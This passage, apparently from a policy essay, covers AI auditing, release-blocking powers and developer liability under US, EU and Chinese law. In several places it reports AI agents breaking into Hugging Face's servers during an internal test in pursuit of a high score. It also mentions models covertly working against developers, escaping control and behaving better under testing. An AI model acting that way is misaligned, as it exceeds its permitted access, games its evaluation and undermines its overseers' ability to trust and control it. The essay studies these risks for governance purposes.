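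Kraakman also distinguished "bouncers", who keep wrongdoers out of a market, from "chaperones", who watch over a client during a continuing relationship. An auditor who certifies a model before release would be a bouncer, while one who works inside the company for months would be a chaperone and would have a better chance of noticing trouble during training or internal use.

Reputation gives an auditor a further reason to refuse. A firm with many clients sells the same thing to all of them, a signature that outsiders trust, and it could lose most of its business by protecting one client. Suppose an auditor has n clients who pay equal fees, and that it will lose one of them if it refuses to sign. If it signs, there is a chance s that the client's misconduct comes to light, after which a share k of the other clients leave. An auditor that cares only about fees will refuse if

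s × k × (n − 1) > 1

If s is 10% and k is 50%, an auditor with 100 clients expects to lose about five fees by signing and saves only one, so it refuses. With six clients it expects to lose a quarter of a fee, so it signs. On these illustrative figures, an auditor needs at least 22 clients before refusing is more profitable than signing, and one that examines only frontier developers will struggle to find that many. A large accounting firm has thousands of other clients, but that does not guarantee honesty, since the firm that approved Enron's accounts had thousands too. The argument also holds only if the other clients want a strict auditor. They will if their own customers or insurers care about the signature, but some may prefer a firm known to be lenient.

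### Three different things to check

"Audit" can refer to quite different kinds of work, and a company could pass one kind and fail another. An example is the hypothetical developer whose model can help someone make a biological weapon.

An auditor might check only whether the company followed its safety framework. The auditor would use the company's records to check whether it ran the tests it described and whether the right managers saw the results. This requires access to documents and staff but no outside standard, because the framework serves as the standard. If the framework lets managers weigh the danger against the benefits, and they did so, an honest auditor has to confirm that the company complied.

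An auditor who judges whether the company's framework is adequate could object that no sensible framework would permit such a release. But unless there is some agreement on what a good framework contains, the company will reply that the auditor merely has a different opinion.

Testing the model itself takes the most expertise. The auditor would try to break the safeguards and measure how much the model helps someone who has laboratory training. In this case, the tests would confirm what the company already knew. They would be more useful at a company that had tested badly or not at all.

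### State laws on audits and auditors

Illinois is the first state to require audits of frontier developers. Under SB 315, large developers must have an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028. The developer is responsible for getting the audit, so it will presumably choose and pay the auditor. The developer also writes the framework, so the auditor can most easily check whether the company followed it, which requires internal records as well as the published document. The law's fines may make a developer more careful, but they are imposed only after a violation. Because audits are annual rather than tied to releases, a model released soon after one audit may be in public use for most of a year before the next.

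California has started regulating AI auditors but does not yet require audits. SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a class of "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency has recognized as competent to assess the risks of AI systems. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a company that chooses to hire one of these organizations may pay "reasonable market rates", but the fee cannot depend on the result. The law does not list what the company must show the auditor, so the two will have to settle that in their contract.

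SB 813 offers companies one legal incentive to commission an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the company had an audit under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The clause does not mention the audit's outcome. A company that failed its audit probably wouldn't bring it up in court, but the victims' lawyers might.

The law defines a "covered AI audit" as a check on the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so such an audit could check whether they did. A California State Assembly analysis shows that an earlier version also counted assessments under an "advanced safety standard", so the definition would have covered the quality of a company's safeguards. The final text leaves this out, though the organizations must still show that they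 can assess a system's risks.

AB 1405, signed the same day, sets rules for the auditors. From 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell covered audits in California. According to Mondaq, they may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. Their reports must state whether the company followed its internal safety standards, and must describe any deficiencies and how to correct them. The auditor gives this report to the audited company, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not seek a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards.

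An auditor that breaks these rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer the case to the Attorney General. AB 1405 sets no comparable penalty for a developer that fails an audit.

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom shortened the timetable through the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order moved the deadline for the verification organizations' criteria from January 2028 to 1 May 2027, and for the register from January 2029 to 1 December 2027. Newsom also asked for advice on placing verification organizations inside the developers' offices, and on having them check the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already file.

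The advice delivered in November went well beyond the September laws. It recommended compulsory testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The testing and the proposed state standards would together cover compliance, the adequacy of safeguards and the models themselves. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that auditors would need "sufficient access" to the models and would give regulators their unredacted findings. Officials could then learn of a danger before release, and from someone other than the developer. But the legislature would first have to enact the recommendations.

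### The draft federal law and the White House Accord

The most demanding audit duty proposed in Congress is in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published in June 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire licensed independent auditors every six months. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the auditors would have full access to company records, personnel and systems. They would check whether the developer was complying with its own safety plan. An auditor who saw clear evidence of danger might therefore still have to report that the company had followed its plan.

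Under the draft, companies that failed to comply could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The earlier inequality for release decisions shows why the daily rate matters. In one illustrative case, the company stood to gain $60 million from an early release that broke its framework, and expected to lose $30 million from bad publicity. A 50% chance of a penalty would deter it only if the penalty exceeded $60 million. At the maximum rate, a single violation would reach that level in 61 days. If an auditor with full access raised the chance of a penalty to 90%, 34 days would be enough.

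For three years, the draft would also stop states from regulating how companies build AI models, so it could displace the Illinois audits. The draft's own audit requirement would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported in June that the sponsors had not said when, or whether, they would formally introduce the bill.

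Auditors should start work sooner under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made in September 2026. The companies have promised to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The White House statement, as quoted by the Russian state news agency Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), also promises a "roadmap and timeline" by the end of December for technical controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

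On this timetable, an auditor could be in place a month before the standards. Because the companies hire the auditors and their commitments are voluntary, a company that fails its audit risks political pressure and embarrassment more than a legal penalty.

OpenAI has given the fullest account so far of what outsiders will see. In November it named four organizations whose staff will work with its internal systems, partly to meet its commitments under the Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine selected models, some unreleased, to learn whether they could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will look for gaps in the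 company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

This is much closer to a chaperone than a yearly audit is. It includes testing the models and, in Transluce's case, judging whether the company's methods are good enough. But OpenAI describes the result as public reporting, and OpenAI still decides whether to release a model.

Critics say the assessors will see too little. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organizations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches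 Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Under that rule, an engineer with doubts about a release may well keep quiet. OpenAI answers that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen access over time.

### An industry regulator, or certification in return for legal protection

Some AI companies want an industry body like FINRA, the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them and can expel them. Members' fees pay for much of its work, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in July 2026. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an organization that would test advanced models before release, according to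 *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

The details of such a body are undecided. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026), an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, lists the powers it might have. The body could set testing standards, accredit auditors, demand access to models and internal records, order a company to fix a problem, or suspend a release. If federal law made its certificate a condition of release, the body would be a gatekeeper in Kraakman's full sense. For the developer, this would closely resemble an approval rule run by a private organization.

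This power creates a constitutional difficulty. American courts let private bodies help regulate an industry if public officials keep the ultimate authority. In a case brought by the broker Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the merits. If a private AI regulator refused to approve a model, a public agency would probably need to review that decision in the same way. Closer review would bring back more of the delays of ordinary regulation.

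Frazier would split the work among several private bodies, each answering to an agency with expertise in its field. A body for biological risks might report to the Department of Health and Human Services, and one for cyberattacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The private bodies would run the tests, while a federal agency would make or promptly review any decision to suspend a release. In the example of the biological weapon, specialists could refuse to certify the model, and officials could then order its release suspended. A single federal office would set minimum standards for all the tests, to discourage developers from looking for the most lenient tester.

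*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes rewarding developers who submit to audits. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards, and a developer could choose one to certify it and audit it every year. In return, people harmed by a user's misuse of the developer's models could not sue the developer under tort law, which makes people pay for injuries they cause. Developers would compare the bodies partly on cost, which suggests that developers would pay the body they chose. Ball largely lets the bodies decide how to audit, and therefore how much access auditors would have.

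A developer that failed an audit could lose its protection from lawsuits but could still release its model. The more it feared being sued, the more this would restrain it. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, or harm from the developer's own use of a model, as when one escapes during an internal test. If someone used the hypothetical company's model to make a weapon, the victims' families could therefore argue, even if the company had a certificate, that it was reckless to release a model whose safeguards it knew to be weak.

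Ball also addresses the risk that auditors will compete by being lenient. If the commission withdraws a private body's licence, every developer that the body certified loses its protection, including those that did nothing wrong. This gives each client a reason to avoid lax auditors, which is the pressure from other clients that Kraakman's theory relies on. Ball calls this a blunt instrument. There are so few frontier developers that withdrawing one licence might expose half the industry to lawsuits at once, so a commission might hesitate to do it.

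SB 813 began as a bill of this kind. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he published the plan, sponsored the bill. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an early version in which certification created a legal presumption that could shield developers in court. The final law merely lets a court take an audit into account.

| Scheme | What auditors would check | Who pays | After a failed audit |
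|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Mainly whether the developer followed its framework | Developer, presumably | Possible fines for violations |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Compliance with state law, including the framework | Developer, if it chooses an audit | Report goes to the developer; a court may consider the audit |
| Draft Great American AI Act | Whether the developer followed its framework | Developer | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |
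| White House Accord | Internal safety controls; at OpenAI, also models and testing methods | Developer | No legal penalty |
| FINRA-style body | Potentially frameworks, their adequacy and models | Members, if it copies FINRA | Possible refusal or suspension of release |
| Ball's plan | Standards chosen by each private body, which may include model tests | Probably the developer | Loss of protection from misuse lawsuits |

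### Too few auditors and no settled standard

Many of the people best able to test frontier models work for the companies that build them, or did until recently. The independence rules in AB 1405 will keep some of them off audits for a year. Ball also worries about their shareholdings, and suggests requiring auditors' staff to sell their shares in AI companies or limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry. Each of these rules makes audits more credible but worsens the shortage of qualified auditors.

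Ball expects AI to ease the shortage by letting a small team do far more work. METR already relied on AI when it investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which the company provided free. The model METR used came from the same family as one involved in the attack. AI can evidently do some of an auditor's work, but an auditor becomes more dependent on the company it is investigating when that company supplies its tools.

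The shortage is less serious for some audits. Accounting firms already check whether companies follow their own procedures, and AB 1405 makes special provision for licensed accountants. These firms could check a developer's records against its framework without knowing how to test a model for biological dangers. A law that required only this kind of audit could therefore start sooner, but a company that honestly followed a weak framework would pass.

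The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature" because no objective standards or professional frameworks existed for judging AI auditors. According to Citizen Portal's summary of the hearing, the Chamber warned that a register without clear standards would "breed distrust". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reports that researchers still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to, and that there is little agreement about which risks matter most. An auditor who expects the company to challenge a refusal based on such evidence might sign to avoid the dispute.

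Supporters of AB 1405 reply that registered auditors could give the public the same kind of confidence that audited accounts give investors. They called the law a first step. SB 813 takes another by setting up working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to identify standards. Auditing may also have to come before good standards, since auditors learn which tests work by using them. In the meantime, auditors can hold a company to its own framework without general agreement about risk, though being audited this way gives companies another reason to keep their frameworks vague.

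### Auditors whom the developers pay

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). SB 813's rule against fees that depend on the result does not remove this pressure, because an auditor can receive the same fee for a favorable or unfavorable report and still lose next year's contract after an unfavorable one.

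The proposed remedy is to have developers pay their auditors but not choose them. Experts convened by California Governor Gavin Newsom suggested that the state consider having officials assign auditors to companies. They also recommended that the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those that were not independent enough. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate organization to handle accreditation and funding, because companies now either test their own systems or choose who tests them.

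In the earlier inequality, an auditor with six clients signed because refusing would cost it a fee. If the state assigned the company's next auditor, refusing would no longer cost the auditor that fee, and even a small risk of exposure would be a reason to refuse. This works only if companies cannot get round the state's choice, for instance by persuading officials to replace a strict auditor. The company would also keep control of much of what the auditor sees, unless the law gave auditors a right of access as broad as the one in the federal draft.

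The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that without changes of this kind, outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". California's new law allows for this, since a developer can choose its auditor, negotiate what the auditor will see, pay for the audit, and later tell a court that it was audited.

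## The case for blocking releases or making developers pay for harm

An auditor who refuses to approve a dangerous model can stop its release only if the law gives the refusal legal force. Some critics of disclosure rules want the law to let officials block releases, while others want it to make developers pay for the harm. Both groups think that an accurate description of a danger does too little to remove it, whoever writes the description.

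### Why critics want more than a description

Most of the argument for a power to block appears in Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*, an essay on SB 53, and in the paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI, against using the law as a federal model. It has four steps:

1. An advanced AI model could cause a catastrophe.
2. A developer can comply with SB 53 and still release a model that it knows could cause one.
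3. Publicity will not reliably make the developer hold the model back.
4. The law therefore needs a safety standard, and an authority that can stop models that fall short of it.

SB 53 is based on the premise that a model could cause a catastrophe, since its main duties concern that risk. ARI adds that several developers reported in 2025 that their models might increase biological dangers, and that several had found people using their models for cyberattacks.

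The hypothetical company that found a biological weapons risk could comply with SB 53 and still release its model. ARI objects that the Act would not require the company to reduce the risk, even once people were using the model. Stanford Law School's essay also objects that the Act does not forbid releasing a model that fails the developer's own tests.

The claim about publicity has the weakest support. The essay argues that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash, environmental impact statements have not halted ecological damage, and nutrition labels have not solved obesity. These examples show that disclosure left serious problems unsolved, but not how much worse the problems would have been without it. The crash is also poor evidence for stricter rules, because several big banks failed even though officials supervised them and required them to hold capital against losses.

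Even if publicity fails to prevent harmful releases, a power to block them helps only if someone can tell which models are too dangerous. ARI proposes letting federal agencies turn the industry's best practices into binding standards, change which companies the law covers, and act quickly in an emergency. It praised New York's RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it, because that version prohibited developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The governor's amendments later aligned much of the Act's wording with SB 53, which has no such prohibition.

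### What SB 1047 would have changed

The vetoed SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Stanford Law School's essay describes this as a ban on models that failed defined safety tests, but the final bill left developers to choose the tests and write them into a safety protocol.

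The Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a release, but developers would not have needed an official's approval for each one. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation.

SB 53 only requires the hypothetical company's managers to summarize the assessment behind their belief that the benefits outweigh the risk. Under SB 1047, they might have had to defend that belief before a judge.

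In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost and ignored how people would use them. He feared it would give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He was objecting more to the bill's threshold than to a power to block releases, and SB 53 uses largely the same threshold.

### Powers over release in Europe and China

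Article 93 of the EU's AI Act already allows the European Commission to ask a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission may first hold talks with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers binding. A developer that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the hypothetical company with $2 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $60 million, compared with $1 million for one violation of SB 53.

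Developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model, so the Commission will usually act after people have started using it. Acting then can work if the model runs on the developer's own computers, but the online law and policy journal Just Security points out that it cannot work once people have downloaded the model's weights.

China comes closer to an approval rule. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, if they offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that can influence public opinion. Officials call this a filing, but they examine the service and can delay its registration, which a company needs in practice to launch. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of a sample of the model's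 answers are acceptable.

Much of this testing concerns political content, which shows that a government can use its power to block releases for purposes other than safety. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that American vetting could be used this way too. If a company can earn nothing from a model until the government approves it, officials can demand concessions that have little to do with safety. A narrow legal test and quick court appeals would reduce this risk, but they would also slow efforts to stop a dangerous model. The Chinese rules do not cover models that a company develops and uses internally without offering them to the public.

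### Voluntary tests and an improvised ban in Washington

The United States has no federal law written to let officials block an AI model. Instead, the government has tested models by agreement with their developers. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often remove a model's safeguards for these tests so that officials can see what the model can do. The results inform the government and may lead a company to improve its product, but CAISI cannot veto a release.

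President Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May about the government's early access to AI models, but withdrew it over concerns that it would hurt American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted to cut this to 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The version he signed on 2 June reduced the limit to 30 days.

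The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order says this part does not authorize compulsory licensing. Because the tests concern cyberattacks, the hypothetical company's model might never be covered, however much it helped with biological weapons.

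Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) noted in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that companies face no penalty for staying out but may then find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the government stopped a release anyway. It used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, which had unveiled the models only days earlier, disabled both for all users. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, described the result as a de facto ban in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*.

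Two weeks later the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. The same day, OpenAI said that only government-approved customers could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Altman said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". By July both companies' strongest models had received "nods from the government" before their wide release (Axios, 2026, *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*).

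The federal government can therefore stop some releases, at least for a while, without a new law. But export controls apply because foreigners might get the technology, whether or not the model is safe for Americans to use. The companies also had no published standard to meet. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the text had still not been released. Without the standard or the test results, outsiders cannot judge whether a model that officials stopped was dangerous.

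### What Congress is considering

In September 2026 the Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, were negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, they wanted to give the government a clearer power to block a model it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers of the most advanced models would also owe a "duty of care" to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. States would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks.

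The commerce secretary could also have asked a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable precautions, and could have sent government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Nobody had settled what "reasonable" would mean. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests, and that the negotiators had published no text.

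The talks had stopped by the end of the month. Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Democrats won both chambers and take over in January 2027. Cruz now hopes for an agreement on catastrophic risk in the new Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in early December on what a final bill should contain or whether it should override state laws. Trump has suggested he would not sign new rules for AI.

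Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes three other proposals, which differ in how soon the government could act. The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in June, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, internal use or release if it presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents. A bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency existed.

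Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill of its own. Outside evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found certain kinds of imminent risk. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. The judge could act only on a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), none of the incidents that leading laboratories have recently disclosed caused damage on that scale. An evaluator who examined the hypothetical company's model would probably have to report it, but the department would still have to persuade a judge that an attack was likely soon.

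| Power | Who could stop a model | At what stage | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Usually after release | In force, with fines since August |
| Chinese registration | Cyberspace Administration | Before public launch | In force |
| US export controls | Commerce Department | When foreigners have or could get access | Used against Anthropic in June |
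| Senate draft | Federal government, subject to court challenge | Before release | Talks stalled, no published text |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Development, internal use or release | Introduced in the House |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | After certain incidents | Proposed |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Release or use | Private draft |

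An American law requiring developers to get a licence would also have to withstand legal challenges. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) identifies risks under the First Amendment and administrative law. It also argues that the government would have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because officials generally cannot take that interest away without a fair procedure. An emergency power that a company can challenge before a judge should be easier to defend than a general duty to wait for permission.

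### What drug approval depends on

People who want AI models to pass a test before release often cite the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, called for a similar system in 2026, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined whether FDA-style approval would suit AI in *An FDA for AI?*

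Under approval regulation, the regulator makes a company test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. A drug company, for example, registers a molecule before testing it on people. It runs trials in phases, which the regulator follows at roughly the same time as the company, and then submits a huge file of results. After approving the drug, the regulator can still demand more studies or withdraw it.

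The tests and the veto strengthen each other. A company follows the regulator's testing instructions, and tests more than it otherwise would, because it cannot sell the drug without acceptable results. It also wants to stay on good terms with the officials who will judge its next product.

But the system works only under conditions that medicine took most of a century to develop. Unlike a molecule, an AI model can change after approval. The developer or its customers can retrain it or connect it to new tools, and each change may alter the danger. A regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product that needs its own approval.

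Drug regulators also know fairly well what to look for. Researchers have studied liver damage from medicines for decades, so they can define it, measure it in thousands of patients and estimate its probability. For many AI dangers, nobody can reliably estimate the probability, and there are some that nobody has thought of yet. Testers can try to break a model's safeguards, but they will mostly try attacks they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in a test than it does in use.

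The regulator must be able to see that a company is developing a product and testing it. Clinical trials involve hospitals, doctors and statisticians outside the company, while an AI developer can run tests on its own computers and need not show anyone the results. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and AI has nothing comparable. Even in medicine, companies had by 2013 fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008.

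Some of these obstacles are smaller than they were in 2024. CAISI now tests unreleased models, and California's proposed safety rules would give auditors access during training. A few large companies still build the most capable models, and training them takes so much computing power that suppliers can often detect a big training run. But danger may have become harder to measure. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do.

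Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions may not exist yet but could develop. The 1906 law let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but not block them in advance. Congress added review before sale in 1938, after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people, and required proof of effectiveness in 1962. Lighter rules for AI could produce similar lessons. But they warn that this gradual method may fail for the worst risks, because a society might not recover from the disaster it would have to learn from.

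Release is also a late point to intervene. A rejected drug poses little danger on a shelf, but someone could steal an unreleased model, or it could cause harm during a test. A veto over release would not have stopped OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face during internal testing. Among the American proposals in the table, the FRONTIER Act expressly covers development and internal use.

### Blocking safe models and passing dangerous ones

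Any authority that decides on releases will sometimes block a safe model and sometimes pass a dangerous one. Suppose r is the probability that a model is dangerous, D is the damage if the authority releases a dangerous one, and B is the benefit people lose if it blocks a safe one. Blocking is the better choice if

r × D > (1 − r) × B

which means that r must be greater than B/(B + D). If blocking a safe model costs the public $200 million and releasing a dangerous one causes $10 billion in damage, the authority should block any model with more than about a 2% chance of being dangerous. These figures are illustrative. An authority that cannot tell whether the chance is 0.1% or 10% gets no answer from the formula, and this is the position in which Carpenter and Ezell think an AI regulator may find itself.

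A good test can make the decision much easier. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test flags 8 of them but also wrongly flags 99 of the 990 safe ones. More than nine in ten of the 107 flagged models are then safe. On the same figures, blocking them all still makes sense, because it avoids $80 billion in damage and loses $19.8 billion in benefits. But if dangerous models behave safely during testing and the test flags only one of them, blocking the flagged models avoids $10 billion in damage and still loses $19.8 billion in benefits, so the authority would do better to ignore the test.

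The June ban may have been too cautious. According to Lawfare, the shutdown of Mythos was a response to a vulnerability that Anthropic said was common in many openly available models, and it was a sign that the government risked overreaching. If Anthropic was right, the ban removed little danger and kept a useful tool from people who defend computer systems. OpenAI made a similar complaint about the limits on GPT-5.6.

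AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* raises the same concern as Guha and colleagues, that licensing protects established companies, and proposes letting standards develop from practical experience instead. But that experience comes from releases, some of which may cause the harm that a standard should have prevented.

Blocking a safe model can be easier to correct than approving a dangerous one. If officials block a safe model for 30 days, users lose 30 days of access. If they approve a dangerous model that runs on the developer's computers, the developer can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June, though perhaps only after someone has misused it. If they approve a dangerous model for download, they cannot correct the mistake. The case for a power to block is therefore strongest for downloads and for short delays, and weakest for a permanent ban on a model that its developer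 can still control.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under liability rules, officials do not have to predict which models are dangerous. The developer decides whether to release a model and pays for the harm if it was wrong. Under negligence, which is the ordinary rule, victims must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injuries. Under strict liability, they must show only that the activity caused the harm, even if the developer was careful.

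American courts sometimes judge reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a release creates a 1% chance of $5 billion in damage, an expected loss of $50 million. A $20 million safeguard that halved the risk would save $25 million on average, so a company that did without it would be negligent. Removing the rest of the risk would cost another $40 million and save only $25 million, so reasonable care would not require it.

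A careful company therefore buys the first safeguard and, under negligence, owes nothing if the disaster happens anyway. Under strict liability, it still faces an expected bill of $25 million. If the release would earn only $15 million after the cost of the safeguard, the company would go ahead under negligence but not under strict liability, so strict liability can stop a release that a careful, honest developer would otherwise make. It can also stop releases that would do more good than harm, because a developer pays for all the harm but does not receive all the benefits that users get from a model.

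In the opinion article *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues for strict liability. If an OpenAI employee had broken into another company's servers to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have had to pay, even if it had hired and trained the employee carefully. But the law does not treat an AI system as an employee or a person with duties, so Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI or its staff were negligent.

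It could be hard for a victim suing OpenAI to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. The best evidence against OpenAI is that it had weakened the models' safeguards for the test, but testing a less restricted model has real benefits. The company had also trained the models not to behave this way and had isolated the test from the internet. Nobody has settled what reasonable care requires in this field, even developers cannot verify whether a model will behave as intended, and most of the evidence belongs to the company being sued.

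Courts apply strict liability to activities that remain dangerous despite reasonable care, such as blasting with explosives, crop dusting and keeping wild animals. Weil thinks frontier AI should be treated the same way, because OpenAI's precautions were not obviously careless and still failed. The comparison is stronger for an AI agent that escapes from a test than for a chatbot that gives a poor answer, because the risk of escape is what makes the activity hazardous.

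Lawmakers could instead treat an AI system as having the duties of a person and make its developer liable for it, as an employer is for an employee. Weil points out that this would leave a gap, because an employer usually pays for wrongs that an employee commits while doing the job, but not for those committed for purely private reasons. OpenAI's models were trying to get a high score on a test they had been given, so the company would probably be liable. If a model instead pursued a goal it had acquired by accident in training, the failure would be more alarming, but the company might escape liability.

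Bills in Rhode Island and New York would close that gap by making developers pay for harm even if they had been careful. The bills would apply when an AI system did something that would be a legal wrong if a human did it, and no user or intermediary had intended it or been negligent. In Congress, Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' operators and developers.

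### Damage that no company can pay for, and harm that nobody can trace

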